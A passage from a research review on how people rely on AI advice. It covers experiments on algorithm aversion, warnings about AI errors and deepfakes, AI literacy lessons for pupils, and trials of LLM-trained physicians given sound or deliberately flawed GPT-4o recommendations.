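
The researchers attribute the difference to the effort of repeatedly weighing advice against one's own opinion. The experts did report less mental effort when the AI sometimes abstained, but the researchers estimate that this accounts for only about 2 of the 15 percentage points. The effect seems to depend on how expert people believe they are, because their actual accuracy on the questions did not predict how they responded to abstention. Since all the advice was good, the experiment did not test whether abstention would also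 make experts accept more bad advice.

### What this predicts about training in doubt

If people react to a lesson as they did to the forecasting model's results, showing them an AI's mistakes should make them reject its good advice as well as its bad advice. The lesson would raise their threshold for accepting advice without improving their ability to tell good advice from bad. Stating an error rate might have a similar effect. In the mathematics-test experiments, most people refused to use the model unchanged after only reading that it was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. In the first business-school experiment, most people who knew nothing about the model's accuracy agreed to use it unchanged. The tasks were different, so this comparison is only suggestive.

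Showing people an AI's successes alongside its mistakes might not stop them from rejecting it. People who saw the business-school model beat them still avoided it. In *Hot Hands or Cold Bots?*, Herold, Lambrecht and Wengström (2025) showed 900 people identical records of right and wrong predictions, which they attributed to an AI, a human forecaster or a random device. A better record raised people's expectations most when they thought it belonged to a human. A run of good answers may therefore restore less confidence in an AI than in a person.

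There is good reason to think training could do better, though. The people who watched the forecasting model fail learned that it made errors, but not how to recognise one. Nothing obvious in a student's file showed that the model was about to be wrong, so they could judge it by little except its overall record. A course can teach the signs of a wrong answer and let people practise looking for them on a failing system. If AI errors in a given task have such signs, seeing examples could help people tell right answers from wrong ones. Otherwise, more examples will mostly teach people that the AI is unreliable.

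The effect should also depend on how much people trust the AI to begin with. The business-school participants overestimated the model, and lowering their opinion of it was harmful only because they also overestimated themselves and the model was still better than they were. If an AI is less accurate than the people it advises, accepting less of its advice will often improve their decisions. Teaching doubt to self-described experts is more worrying, because they already accept relatively little advice.

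### Refusal that isn't about accuracy

Dietvorst and colleagues call avoiding a better algorithm an error, and in their experiments it cost people money. But people may have reasons to refuse that are unrelated to accuracy. Dietvorst and colleagues cite earlier suggestions that people find algorithms dehumanising, or think it unethical to leave important decisions to them. Someone who must answer for a decision may also want to make it herself. Chen and colleagues ask who would be accountable for errors if an AI judged better than teachers and teachers tended to follow it. A tutor who overrules the AI because she is responsible for the student may know how accurate it is, but the usual measures still count each correct answer she rejects as under-reliance.

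Antoniou (2025), in *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion*, distinguishes aversion based on beliefs about ability from aversion based on a dislike of choosing an algorithm. Her participants evaluated answers to economics questions, with varying information about whether a human or an algorithm had written them, and did not systematically favour the human answers. However, judging an answer is different from handing over a decision. The forecasting experiments suggest that people care about control for its own sake, because most participants who were equally confident in the model and the human forecaster still chose the human.

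These motives matter for training because teaching people about accuracy gives them no reason to abandon them. Such motives may be legitimate when the person refusing the advice bears the consequences, but they are harder to defend when a patient or a loan applicant does. They also can't easily explain the central result of the business-school experiment. All four groups faced the same decision with the same responsibility for it, yet the share who chose the model was about two thirds in the groups that hadn't seen it make mistakes and about a quarter in those that had.

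## Telling people that the AI can be wrong: two studies that disagree

The easiest way to teach people to doubt AI is to tell them, before they start, that it makes mistakes. Such a warning doesn't tell them how to recognise a wrong answer, so it might only make them accept less advice, right or wrong. Two research groups have tested such warnings and reached opposite conclusions. Peters and Scharlau found that an instruction to stay sceptical did not improve people's decisions. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, concluded that warnings help people resist wrong advice.

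### An instruction to stay sceptical

Peters and Scharlau ran four experiments with a total of 131 people. In two, one in a laboratory and one online, people sorted geometric shapes into two types by a rule they had to work out from examples. In the other two, they judged whether pictures of faces and everyday objects were photographs or AI-generated images. Everyone sorted 216 images alone, then sorted images with advice in a later session.

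The mock AI was right about 90% of the time for the first 72 images. Its accuracy then fell to 75%, 60% and 45% over three blocks of 24 images, and returned to 90% for the last 72.

Before the second session, both groups read that the AI had done very well in a test but could still make some errors, and that they should use its classifications. One group also read that the AI's errors can be obvious to humans, and that human intuition is a useful guide even to the less obvious ones. The researchers told this group to remain cautious and decide for themselves when to rely on the AI.

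Peters and Scharlau measured how much the advice improved each person's sorting. They used d′, here a measure of how well people told the two categories of image apart, not how well they told right advice from wrong. Average d′ rose from 0.95 without advice to 1.83 with it. The gain was 0.85 for people with the sceptical instruction and 0.89 for those without. When the advice was right, d′ rose by 1.4 with the instruction and 1.5 without it. When the advice was wrong, d′ fell by 0.64 with the instruction and 0.68 without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

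The paper also gives the share of right and wrong advice that each group accepted. We can use these figures to work out how well people told right advice from wrong, and where they set their threshold for accepting advice.

| | Without the sceptical instruction | With the sceptical instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted | 85.9% | 85.1% |
| Wrong advice accepted | 46.0% | 44.2% |
| d′ for advice | 1.17 | 1.19 |
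| Threshold (c) | −0.49 | −0.45 |
| Final answers correct | 79.4% | 79.2% |

The groups are almost identical on every measure, even if we count only the images where the advice contradicted a person's answer from the first session. On those images, both groups switched to right advice about 74% of the time and to wrong advice about 34% or 35% of the time.

### Did the instruction make people worse?

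Peters and Scharlau write in their abstract that the instruction "does not improve but rather worsens" performance, but the evidence that it worsens performance is weak. The plausible ranges for the two overall gains, 0.78 to 0.93 and 0.82 to 0.95, largely overlap. The clearest sign of harm is the smaller gain from correct advice. But with only two categories, a person who receives correct advice sorts the image correctly exactly when she accepts it. A real loss should therefore appear as lower acceptance of correct advice, and that acceptance differed by less than one percentage point.

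The results also differed across the four experiments. The instruction seemed to help people who sorted shapes in the laboratory and to hurt those who sorted the same shapes online. It made little difference to people who judged photographs. In their discussion, Peters and Scharlau describe the overall result more cautiously, as no change with a small tendency to worsen. The safest conclusion is that the instruction had almost no effect.

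Telling people that the AI can be wrong may have had no effect because it didn't make them distrustful. The two groups reported similar levels of trust and distrust throughout, so the experiments provide little evidence about the effects of distrust. Across both groups, people who reported more distrust lost less from wrong advice but also gained less from right advice, as we would expect if they had a higher threshold for accepting advice. This is only a correlation, and people who were good at the task may have had more reason to distrust the AI.

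Even a long run of errors changed people's stated trust more than their behaviour. Their trust fell when the AI's accuracy dropped and did not recover when the advice improved. Yet in the final blocks both groups sorted images about as well as they had before the errors, so they were apparently using the advice much as before.

### Warnings about a biased diagnostic aid

Vicente and Matute asked people to imagine they were clinicians diagnosing an invented disease. Each picture showed a tissue sample of dark and light cells, and the diagnosis depended on which colour was more common. After passing a practice test, people classified 60 samples with recommendations from a supposed AI and then 25 more without it.

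The AI was wrong about every sample with one mix of cells and right about all the others, so ten of its 60 recommendations were wrong. That mix was 40% dark and 60% light in the first experiment, and 60% dark and 40% light in the other two. None of the wrong recommendations came at the very start, because the researchers did not want people to form a bad first impression of the AI.

In the first experiment, with 175 students, one group read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, another read that 80% were correct, and a third read nothing about its accuracy. The second experiment, with 198 people recruited online, tested a general warning that AI systems are not infallible and can be biased or make wrong recommendations. The third experiment, with 243 people, repeated the second and added a group who read the warning but had no AI.

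The table shows how often people misclassified the samples that the AI got wrong. For comparison, it also shows their errors on samples with the reverse mix, which the AI got right.

| Experiment | What people read about the AI | Errors where the AI was wrong | Errors on the reverse mix, where it was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "20% wrong" | 13% | 7% |
| 1 | "80% correct" | 20% | 6% |
| 1 | Nothing about accuracy | 29% | 5% |
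| 2 | General warning | 17% | 6% |
| 2 | No warning | about 30% | 6% |
| 3 | General warning | 32% | 5% |
| 3 | No warning | 35% | 3% |
| 3 | General warning, but no AI | 4% | 13% |

In the first experiment, people who read "20% wrong" made fewer than half as many errors on these samples as people who read nothing about accuracy. When the AI was right, they did almost as well as the others. On the remaining samples, where one colour was much more common, hardly anyone in any group made a mistake.

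The statistical support for this result is weaker than the averages suggest. The groups differed overall, but only one of Vicente and Matute's pairwise comparisons was significant: in the second half of the samples with AI advice, people who read "20% wrong" made fewer errors than people who read nothing. People who read "80% correct" fell in between and did not differ significantly from either group.

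Vicente and Matute recommend telling users an AI's error rate rather than its accuracy, but their experiment did not show that one description works better than the other. They also cite work by Kim and Song, who compared the same two percentages and found that people accepted fewer of an AI's suggestions after reading either one, with no difference between them. A study by Lacson and colleagues did find that the description mattered, so the question remains open.

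The warning probably did not work by correcting an inflated opinion of the AI. Afterwards, people who had read nothing about its accuracy estimated that 22% of its recommendations had been wrong. The true figure was 17%, and the other two groups' estimates were further off. These people knew roughly how often the AI failed, but they still followed its wrong recommendations more often than people who had been warned. Similarly, Skitka's students in the flight simulator underestimated their aid's accuracy and still failed to check it.

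The general warning had a clear effect in the second experiment, where it cut errors on the misleading samples from about 30% to 17%. In the third, the same words made a difference of only three percentage points, which could be due to chance. Both groups with AI did far worse on these samples than people without it, who got only 4% wrong.

Some people continued to make the AI's mistakes after the researchers switched it off. In the second experiment, unwarned people then misclassified about 28% of the samples that the AI had got wrong, compared with about 14% for warned people. In the third experiment, the figures were 24% for unwarned people, 15% for warned people and 6% for people who had never had the AI. Vicente and Matute conclude that the warning protected people from picking up the AI's bias, because the unwarned group differed significantly from the group without AI and the warned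 group no longer did. But testing whether the warning worked requires comparing the warned and unwarned groups with each other, and they did not differ significantly.

### An easy task hides the cost of doubt

In the second experiment, warned people accepted less wrong advice and just as much right advice, which looks like the result that training in doubt should aim for. However, the task was so easy that people who ignored the AI would have produced nearly the same result.

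In the third experiment, people without AI made about two errors in 60 samples, and people with AI made about four. Anyone who accepted every recommendation would have made ten. Someone who ignored every recommendation would therefore have seemed good at telling right advice from wrong, like the person in the earlier example who never opens the chatbot.

The AI did help with one kind of sample, the reverse mix. In the third experiment, the error rate on these samples was 13% for people without the AI and 3% to 5% for people with it. Warned people had an error rate of 5%. If they had ignored the AI completely, their rate should have been closer to 13%, so most of them probably still used it to some extent. But this comparison uses only one kind of sample, from the experiment where the warning had little effect on people's use of the AI. It also can't show what warned people would do if they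 had to depend on the AI's advice.

A warning can also make people less likely to trust a fair model. Vicente and Matute cite a study by Gaba and colleagues in which an explicit warning about bias had this effect. They conclude from this that warnings should match a model's actual accuracy.

### Why the results might differ

The most obvious difference between the two sets of experiments is how easily people could check the advice. People working alone got about 97% of the tissue samples right, while the AI got 83%. In Peters and Scharlau's experiments, people working alone got about two thirds of the images right, while the AI got about 80%. Someone who rejected all the advice would therefore have scored about 14 percentage points higher than someone who followed all of it in the tissue task, but about 13 points lower in the image task.

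This explains why doubt would have been more useful in the tissue task, but not why the sceptical instruction barely affected how much advice people accepted. Perhaps people who doubt a recommendation tend to keep it if they can't find anything wrong with it. Peters and Scharlau suggest that distrust may help only people who know the subject well. But ease of checking can't be enough to make a warning work, because the tissue task was just as easy to check in Vicente and Matute's third experiment, where the warning did little while the AI was on.

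The AIs also failed in different ways. The diagnostic aid was always wrong about the same mix of cells, so an alert person could learn when to ignore it, but the mock AI in the image experiments made its errors at random. A warning might help by prompting people to look for a pattern in the errors. In the second tissue experiment, 93% of warned people and 82% of unwarned people later reported that they had noticed errors. In the third, where the warning had less effect, the figures were 85% and 81%. These results fit the explanation, but they don't show why the warning prompted more people to notice errors in the second experiment than in the third, when the errors followed the same pattern in both.

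The wording of the warnings explains less of the disagreement. In the tissue experiments, the general warning reduced errors by up to 13 percentage points, not much less than the 16-point difference between the specific warning, "20% wrong", and no information. Peters and Scharlau's instruction was more detailed than the general warning but had less effect.

What the comparison groups were told may matter more. In the image experiments, both groups read that the AI could make errors, so the experiments compared a strong caution with a mild one. In the tissue experiments, the comparison groups read nothing about AI errors. In the second and third of these, they read only that AI recommendations can help to reduce human error. If a brief mention of AI errors has most of the effect of a warning, a stronger caution would add little, but neither set of experiments tested this.

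The available data count against the idea that a warning has to be specific, but they can't separate the other explanations. The tissue task was easier to check, its errors were more predictable, and its comparison group knew less about the AI. Researchers would have to vary these factors one at a time, for example by giving people a task that is easy to check but has random errors.

Chance may also account for some of the disagreement. Vicente and Matute's second and third experiments used the same general warning and nearly the same procedure, yet the effect was large in one and very small in the other. Across both experiments, warned people misclassified an average of about 24% of the misleading samples, and unwarned people about 32%. A benefit this modest would be easy to miss in one experiment and overestimate in another.

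Other research is also mixed. Vicente and Matute describe a study in which Vered and colleagues explained an AI's limitations and possible sources of error to participants, who still followed its wrong recommendations. Peters and Scharlau cite one study in which a disclaimer before a chatbot conversation did not change people's attitudes to its answers, and another in which disclaimers that stayed on screen reduced over-reliance.

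### Warnings about deepfakes

Researchers have found clearer evidence of blanket doubt when they warn people about deepfakes, which are realistic images or videos created or altered with AI. Like people who receive AI advice, viewers can believe something false or reject something true, and a warning may affect how often they make either mistake.

Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow (2022) tested this in two online experiments, reported in *The Negative Consequences of Informing Voters about Deepfakes*. In the first, about 1,400 people watched an actor playing a politician who wanted doctors to try essential oils on cancer patients before conventional medicine. Half saw a real recording and half saw a deepfake of it. Some people in each group also saw a warning above the video that computers can now make people appear to say things they never said. The warning did not indicate whether this video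 was fake.

Everyone then rated on a seven-point scale how strongly they agreed that the video was fake. The warning raised the average rating by 0.5 points for the deepfake and by 0.73 points for the real recording. The difference between those increases could be due to chance, but there was no sign that the warning helped people tell the videos apart.

In the second experiment, 1,925 people watched a real clip from 2002 in which the Republican politician Mitt Romney promised to protect a woman's right to choose an abortion. A true warning about deepfakes raised the share who thought the clip was fake from 24% to 35%. It also left people less well informed about Romney, making them 14 percentage points less likely to accept that he had ever supported access to abortion.

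In signal detection terms, the warning raised people's threshold for believing a video but did not improve their ability to tell real videos from fake ones. Improvement was very unlikely in the first experiment, because Ternovski and colleagues found that unwarned people could not tell the deepfake from the real recording at all, and the warning did not tell people what to look for. *Deepfake detection with and without content warnings* similarly concludes that labels on individual videos did not enable people to see the irregularities by looking more closely.

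Later studies have found smaller or less direct effects on belief in real material. In *Echoes of Doubt*, Tulin, Pantazi and colleagues (2025) showed some of 897 Canadian participants a two-minute video about how people can use AI to create fake political news. Everyone then judged four real and four AI-generated news items, each with a headline and a picture. People who had seen the video called more items fake, whether real or AI-generated, and had almost the same d′ as those who had not (0.14 and 0.12). However, when the researchers calculated a threshold for each person, the groups' thresholds did not differ significantly. The evidence that the video made people more suspicious therefore depends on the method of analysis.

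A warning can also weaken the influence of a real video. Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, showed people a real or deepfake video of an official admitting to taking a bribe. Some first saw a general warning that deepfakes exist. The warning did not make them more likely to call either video fake, but it made them less sure that the official was guilty. On a scale from −3 to 3, the warning lowered average belief in his guilt from 2.18 to 1.49 for the real video and from 2.14 to 0.73 for the deepfake.

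The larger fall for the deepfake might mean that warned people discounted it more readily than the real video. But each group had only about 40 people, and the difference between the warnings' effects on the two videos was not significant. Clark and Lewandowsky recommend avoiding general warnings about deepfakes, because such warnings may encourage people to doubt all videos.

Ternovski and colleagues are more cautious, and limit their conclusion to the alarming kind of message they tested. Lessons that teach people what to look for can have a different effect. *Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment* (Geissler, Robertson and Feuerriegel, 2025) compared five short lessons in an experiment with 1,200 Americans. Some lessons described or showed common errors in deepfake images, and others let people practise spotting them or explained how AI generates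 them. The lessons improved people's recognition of deepfakes by up to 13 percentage points without reducing their trust in real images. However, Geissler and colleagues cite earlier studies in which tips for spotting deepfake images also made people worse at recognising real ones.

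## Short lessons on how AI works: school pupils and the general public

A lesson can cover more than a warning can, including how to check what a chatbot writes. Two studies of school pupils, one in Estonia and one in France, came to opposite conclusions about whether such lessons help. The lessons had different content, and the studies measured success differently.

### Reading about ChatGPT's limits

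Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, gave 36 Estonian pupils aged 18 or 19 eight maths and logic puzzles. Before the puzzles, 17 pupils, chosen at random, read a short introduction to what ChatGPT can do. The other 19 read the same introduction and then a lesson, and spent about three and a half minutes longer reading.

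The lesson explained that ChatGPT works by predicting the next word, and taught pupils how to write a clear prompt. It then warned, with screenshots of real mistakes, that ChatGPT can get questions about the physical world and simple maths and logic wrong, invent facts and repeat social biases. Pupils also read that its mistakes are unpredictable and sound as confident as its correct answers. The lesson ended with advice to ask the same question several times, ask for the reasoning and check facts elsewhere.

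The puzzles came from a competition for pupils four or five years younger. The researchers chose four that ChatGPT had solved and four where its solution was plausible but wrong. Pupils saw each puzzle with a screenshot of ChatGPT's solution and decided whether to use it. If they rejected it, they picked from four other answers. The table includes d′ and the threshold c, calculated from the group averages.

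| | Introduction only | Introduction and lesson |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted | 81% | 63% |
| Wrong advice accepted | 56% | 49% |
| d′ for advice | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| Threshold (c) | −0.51 | −0.15 |

Pupils who had the lesson rejected 37% of the right advice, compared with 19% for the other pupils, a statistically significant difference. They also followed wrong advice slightly less often, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

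These averages look worse than what blanket doubt would produce. If the lesson had only raised the pupils' threshold for accepting advice, they should have accepted about 35% of the wrong advice, but they accepted 49%. Puppart and Aru also doubt that a general aversion to ChatGPT explains the result, because aversion should have reduced over-reliance too. But the study was too small to rule out blanket doubt, since its results are compatible with anything from a fall of about 27 percentage points in over-reliance to a rise of about 13.

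Even the rise in under-reliance is uncertain, and could plausibly be anywhere from about 2 to 33 percentage points. The researchers also excluded five pupils who skimmed the lesson in under 30 seconds. This may have left the lesson group with more careful pupils, who might have rejected more advice even without the lesson.

The lesson didn't make pupils take longer over their decisions, and it isn't clear that more time would have helped. Pupils who took longer over the wrong recommendations accepted fewer of them, but the same was true of the right ones.

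The experiment probably makes rejecting right advice look more harmful than it is. The researchers removed ChatGPT's answer from the later options to stop pupils from refusing automatically and solving every puzzle themselves. A pupil who rejected a right answer therefore always got the puzzle wrong, whereas outside the experiment she might have worked out the same answer alone. Still, the pupils were not very good at these puzzles. After rejecting a wrong recommendation, they chose the correct answer only 32% of the time, when guessing would have given 25%. Overall they got 43% of the puzzles right, compared with the 50% they would have got by accepting every recommendation.

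### Practising with a chatbot

In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026) tested a two-hour workshop in a French school, with pupils typically aged 13 to 15. It covered how language models generate text, why they make mistakes and why a fluent answer may be wrong. Pupils discussed common problems in chatbot answers, then practised in small groups. They received a goal and a prompt, predicted whether the prompt would produce a satisfactory answer, tried it, judged the result and improved the prompt if necessary.

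Two days later, 76 pupils who had attended the workshop and 40 who had not each solved six science problems with a chatbot. Each problem came with a suggested prompt. Three prompts contained the key details and three left out important information, so that the chatbot would probably give a vague or incomplete answer. The pupils didn't know that some prompts were incomplete, but they had the full problem on paper and could compare the prompt with it.

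Clerc and colleagues studied what they call regulation, meaning how pupils monitor and control their use of the chatbot. They measured it by whether pupils accepted the suggested prompt, how they judged the chatbot's answer and whether they asked a follow-up question.

| | No workshop | Workshop |
|---|---|---|
| Complete prompts accepted | 79% | 74% |
| Incomplete prompts accepted | 67% | 52% |
| Follow-up question asked after accepting an incomplete prompt | 28% | 59% |
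| d′ for prompts | 0.28 | 0.53 |
| Final score (out of 20) | 10.3 | 11.4 |

Pupils who had attended the workshop accepted fewer incomplete prompts and asked roughly twice as many follow-up questions after accepting one. The two groups accepted complete prompts about equally often. Both groups were more likely to judge the chatbot's answer correct if it came from a complete prompt, and this tendency was stronger among the workshop pupils. Their final scores were also slightly higher.

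The evidence that this reflects better discrimination is mixed. The difference in d′ for prompts could be due to chance. The workshop seemed to reduce acceptance of incomplete prompts by 15 percentage points and of complete prompts by only 5, but the difference between these effects could also be due to chance. Clerc and colleagues suggest that the workshop mainly made pupils more likely to act on problems they noticed, rather than better at noticing them.

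The study also did not track whether pupils accepted right answers. To protect pupils' privacy, the researchers did not collect the conversations, so they could not check the answer each pupil had judged. They relied on tests showing that the complete prompts generally produced good answers and the incomplete ones poor answers. They did directly measure whether pupils accepted "right advice", but this was a good suggestion about what to ask, not a correct solution.

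Whole classes either attended the workshop or didn't, depending on the timetable. The researchers had no measure of how good the pupils already were at science, so the workshop group may have been slightly stronger from the start. That could explain a gap of about one point out of 20.

### Knowing that, knowing where and noticing

A person may know that AI makes mistakes but not where it makes them, or may know where but still be unable to notice one. This helps explain why the two lessons had different results.

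The Estonian pupils learned that ChatGPT makes mistakes and, to some extent, on which kinds of task. The lesson named maths and logic as weak areas, but all eight puzzles were about maths or logic, so pupils had equal reason to doubt every recommendation. This knowledge might have helped if the test had mixed puzzles with translations, since the introduction described language tasks as one of ChatGPT's strengths. Ibrahim and colleagues recommend this kind of teaching, with simple summaries of how a model is likely to behave, because everyday users can do little with a technical benchmark score.

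To do well on the puzzles, pupils had to notice errors in particular solutions. Some errors were obvious. In a puzzle about weighing five objects, ChatGPT's working gave one object a weight of minus 200 grams, and 19 of the 36 pupils still accepted its answer. The lesson included no practice in finding such errors. It did advise pupils to ask ChatGPT again, but they couldn't do this in the test because they had only a screenshot.

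The French pupils did practise comparing a prompt with a goal and an answer with what they had wanted to know, and the same habit helped them on the test, which used different material. The missing information was also easier to find than a flaw in a chain of reasoning, because it was on the sheet in front of them.

Mistaken doubt also did less harm in the French classroom. A pupil who doubted a good answer could ask another question and lose only a little time, but an Estonian pupil who doubted a correct solution lost the point. The workshop may also have taught pupils what to do with their doubts. Among pupils who had not attended, answers to problems with complete prompts scored about 4 points out of 20 lower when pupils replaced the prompt than when they accepted it. There was no such drop among those who had attended.

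However, some of the disagreement comes from what the researchers counted. General wariness would also have made the French pupils reject more incomplete prompts and ask more follow-up questions. The small change for complete prompts and the sharper judgements of answers count against this explanation, but don't rule it out. If Puppart and Aru had reported only the results for wrong advice, their lesson would have looked harmless and perhaps slightly useful.

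The French workshop was also more than 30 times as long as the Estonian lesson and took place in a classroom rather than on a web page. Nobody has separated the effects of length, practice and the type of test. Giving the Estonian puzzles to pupils who had attended the French workshop would be a good start, showing whether they accepted more right solutions as well as fewer wrong ones.

### The same lesson for different people

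Lessons for the general public can also raise knowledge of AI without clearly helping people notice its attempts to persuade them. *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026) tested training in which people played the role of a language model. Afterwards they scored higher on an AI literacy questionnaire than people without the training, with the largest gain on questions about data. But they rated themselves no better at recognising persuasion by AI.

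Averages may hide effects in opposite directions. In *Exploring the Effects of Machine Learning Literacy Interventions on Laypeople's Reliance* (2022), Chiang and Yin studied machine learning lessons for people without technical training. Reviewing research on improving reliance on AI, Lu, Wang and Yin note in *Does More Advice Help?* (2024) that AI literacy lessons have worked only for people with certain characteristics.

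One such characteristic may be how well people judge their own ability. In *Knowing About Knowing* (2023), people who overestimated their own performance relied too little on an AI system. A tutorial helped them judge their performance more accurately and rely on the AI more appropriately. But the same tutorial could make reliance worse among people who had underestimated themselves.

The tutorial did not change how much people said they trusted the AI, so it may have worked by changing how they judged their own ability. That would fit the business-school experiment, where people who overestimated themselves bet against a model that was better than they were. Telling such people more about the AI's failures would only give them another reason to reject its advice.

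Teachers also can't assume that their students rely on AI too much. *Do Students Rely on AI?* (Zheng, Hao and colleagues, 2025) analysed 315 conversations in which American university students used ChatGPT-4 for quiz questions in autumn 2023. The students relied on it little overall, and many could not use it effectively. They needed to learn how to get useful help from ChatGPT, and a lesson about its mistakes could have made them use it even less. Students today are much more used to chatbots, so these findings may not apply to them.

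### Do people who know more about AI rely on it better?

Another way to study the effect of knowledge is to compare people who already know different amounts about AI. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) did this with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Japan. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether a partly or completely obscured aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's. They then usually saw a recommendation, supposedly from either an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers decided at random whether the recommendation was right.

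The researchers measured each person's background in AI by combining answers to two factual questions, how much the person had heard about AI, and experience with programming and AI applications. After adjusting for characteristics such as age, education and attitudes to AI, they estimated that people with the least background changed their answer 20% of the time when the recommendation came from an AI, compared with 25% for those with a moderate background and 16% for those with the most.

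Horowitz and Kahn explain this as a version of the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. On this view, complete beginners are wary of AI, people who know a little trust it too much, and people who know a lot rely on it appropriately.

The switch rates alone don't show this, because switching 25% of the time may not be too much and 16% could be too little. The paper's results for people who had done badly in the practice rounds are better evidence. When those with little background in AI changed their answer, about half of the changes corrected a mistake and the rest introduced one. Among those with the most background, nearly 70% of the changes corrected a mistake. That suggests they were better at judging when to change an answer, although the share would also be higher if their first answers had been wrong more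 often.

The study also had few participants at the top of the scale. Only 25 answered both factual questions completely correctly, and three quarters scored below about a third of the possible total for background in AI.

Even a precise curve would not show what happens when someone takes a course, because Horowitz and Kahn measured knowledge but did not teach it. People who program may judge computer advice well because of their work, their general ability or years of seeing software fail, and a lesson on AI would give a beginner none of these. Reliance can also lead to familiarity, since people who like using AI tend to learn about it. Adjusting for age and education does not remove these differences.

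The same problem affects a study by Jacobs and colleagues, which Puppart and Aru cite as evidence that AI literacy reduces over-reliance. Clinicians who said they were not at all familiar with machine learning were seven times as likely to choose a treatment that matched the AI's recommendation as those who said they were extremely familiar with it. But the clinicians rated their own familiarity, and the study didn't teach them about machine learning. *Four Types of LLM Reliance and Their Predictors Among Undergraduate Writers* also treats literacy as a predictor, with the hypothesis that students who know more about AI will use it more strategically, rather than use it less.

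Other comparisons suggest the opposite. Neuroscience News' *When Using AI, Users Fall for the Dunning-Kruger Trap in Reverse* describes a study in which people using ChatGPT generally overestimated how well they had done, and those with more AI literacy overestimated by more. The more literate users may have known a lot about how AI fails in general but not noticed when it failed on their own tasks.

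If the curve did show the effect of learning, a short lesson should make complete beginners accept more AI advice, because it would move them from the 20% end towards the 25% peak. But the Estonian lesson reduced acceptance. Those pupils were probably not complete beginners, and they were solving a different kind of problem. Their lesson was also mostly about ChatGPT's failures, whereas people who learn a little about AI from the news, friends or everyday use may hear at least as much about its successes.

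## A twenty-hour AI course for physicians

Some physicians in Pakistan have had far more teaching about AI than the Estonian or French pupils. They took a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. According to the Lahore University of Management Sciences, the training covered how to recognise the AI's mistakes. Ihsan Ayyub Qazi, a computer scientist there, and his colleagues then ran two randomised trials with physicians who had received such training. One tested whether a chatbot helped them, and the other what happened when its advice was wrong.

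In both trials, physicians had 75 minutes to work through up to six vignettes (written descriptions of patients). For each patient, they listed three possible diagnoses with the findings for and against each one, chose the most likely, and proposed up to three next steps. Reviewers who did not know which group a physician was in scored each case as a percentage. The final diagnosis earned at most two points, so the score mostly reflects the written reasoning.

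### Trained physicians with and without a chatbot

*The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* reports a trial of chatbot access that 58 physicians completed between December 2024 and May 2025. Some could use GPT-4o alongside conventional resources, while the others had only conventional resources. Those with GPT-4o scored an average of 71.4% per case, compared with 42.6% for those without it. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 27.5 percentage points, with a plausible range of about 23 to 32. Both groups spent about ten minutes on each case.

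The chatbot helped physicians write fuller answers and, according to AcademicJobs' *Cheap AI Chatbots Transform Medical Diagnoses in Low-Resource Areas*, raised the accuracy of their final diagnoses by 34 percentage points.

Yet GPT-4o scored 82.9% when it worked alone, 11.5 points more than the physicians who could consult it. The physicians gained about 70% of what they could have gained by handing in the chatbot's answers. The gap may reflect under-reliance, but physicians can also score lower than a chatbot without rejecting any of its advice. They may have asked it poor questions and received worse answers than the researchers did. They may also have copied down only part of a good answer, which would lose them marks for reasoning even if they accepted the diagnosis.

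### Errors planted in half the cases

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports the other trial, held in the summer of 2025 with 44 physicians who had all completed the 20-hour course. The researchers offered them a ready-made GPT-4o recommendation for each of six cases, which they could consult or ignore. The researchers left the recommendations unchanged for half the physicians and put deliberate errors into three of the six for the other half.

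The physicians who were offered flawed recommendations scored 73.3%, compared with 84.9% for the others. The adjusted difference was 14.0 points, with a plausible range of about 8 to 20. Those offered flawed recommendations chose the correct diagnosis in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% for the others.

These averages cover all six cases, although only three recommendations were wrong. If the errors did no harm in the other three cases, the physicians lost about 28 points on the flawed ones and still chose the correct diagnosis in between 54% and 62% of them. The errors often misled the physicians, but they were far from accepting every wrong recommendation.

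The errors may have done harm in the other cases too. A physician who notices one serious mistake by the chatbot may start to doubt its correct recommendations, as people did after watching the business-school model fail. Part of the 14-point gap could then come from under-reliance, but an average over all six cases can't separate under-reliance from over-reliance.

About 70% of physicians in each group consulted the chatbot, according to NEJM Clinician, which summarises medical research for doctors. If the planted errors affected only the physicians who consulted it, those physicians lost an average of about 20 points. Not consulting the chatbot protected physicians in the group with planted errors, but those in the group with sound advice missed recommendations that would probably have helped them.

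The group given sound recommendations scored 84.9%, close to GPT-4o's score alone in the access trial. Physicians in that trial who had to prompt GPT-4o themselves scored 71.4%. This suggests that much of the gap between them and GPT-4o alone came from their prompting, despite the course's lessons on it, and less came from rejecting good advice. But the comparison is weak because the two trials may have used cases of different difficulty.

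### Counting both mistakes among physicians

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, counted the two mistakes separately in a study of skin disease. They recruited 46 physicians for their clinical work and did not require them to have studied AI. For each of 16 multiple-choice questions, the physicians gave an answer, saw an AI system's answer and the passages it cited, judged whether each passage supported the AI's answer, and could then revise their own.

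The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They switched to the AI's answer 64.3% of the time when it was right and they had been wrong, and kept their own answer 64.6% of the time when the reverse was true. Those rates give a d′ of about 0.7, with almost no bias toward either answer. General doubt would therefore have made them reject more of the AI's correct answers along with more of its wrong ones, so they needed to get better at telling the two apart.

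Careful evaluation of the evidence only partly provided that. When physicians judged that at least one passage supported the AI's answer, they accepted 76.9% of its corrections but also gave up 15 of 23 correct answers when the AI was wrong. When they judged that no passage did, they accepted only 34% of its corrections and gave up 2 of 25 correct answers when it was wrong. Chanda and colleagues point out that a passage can be about the right disease or drug without establishing the answer. A course that tells physicians to check the sources therefore also has to teach this difference, or checking may make a wrong answer more convincing. The numbers of wrong answers are small, though, and the researchers did not randomize the quality of the citations.

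### Neither trial tested the course

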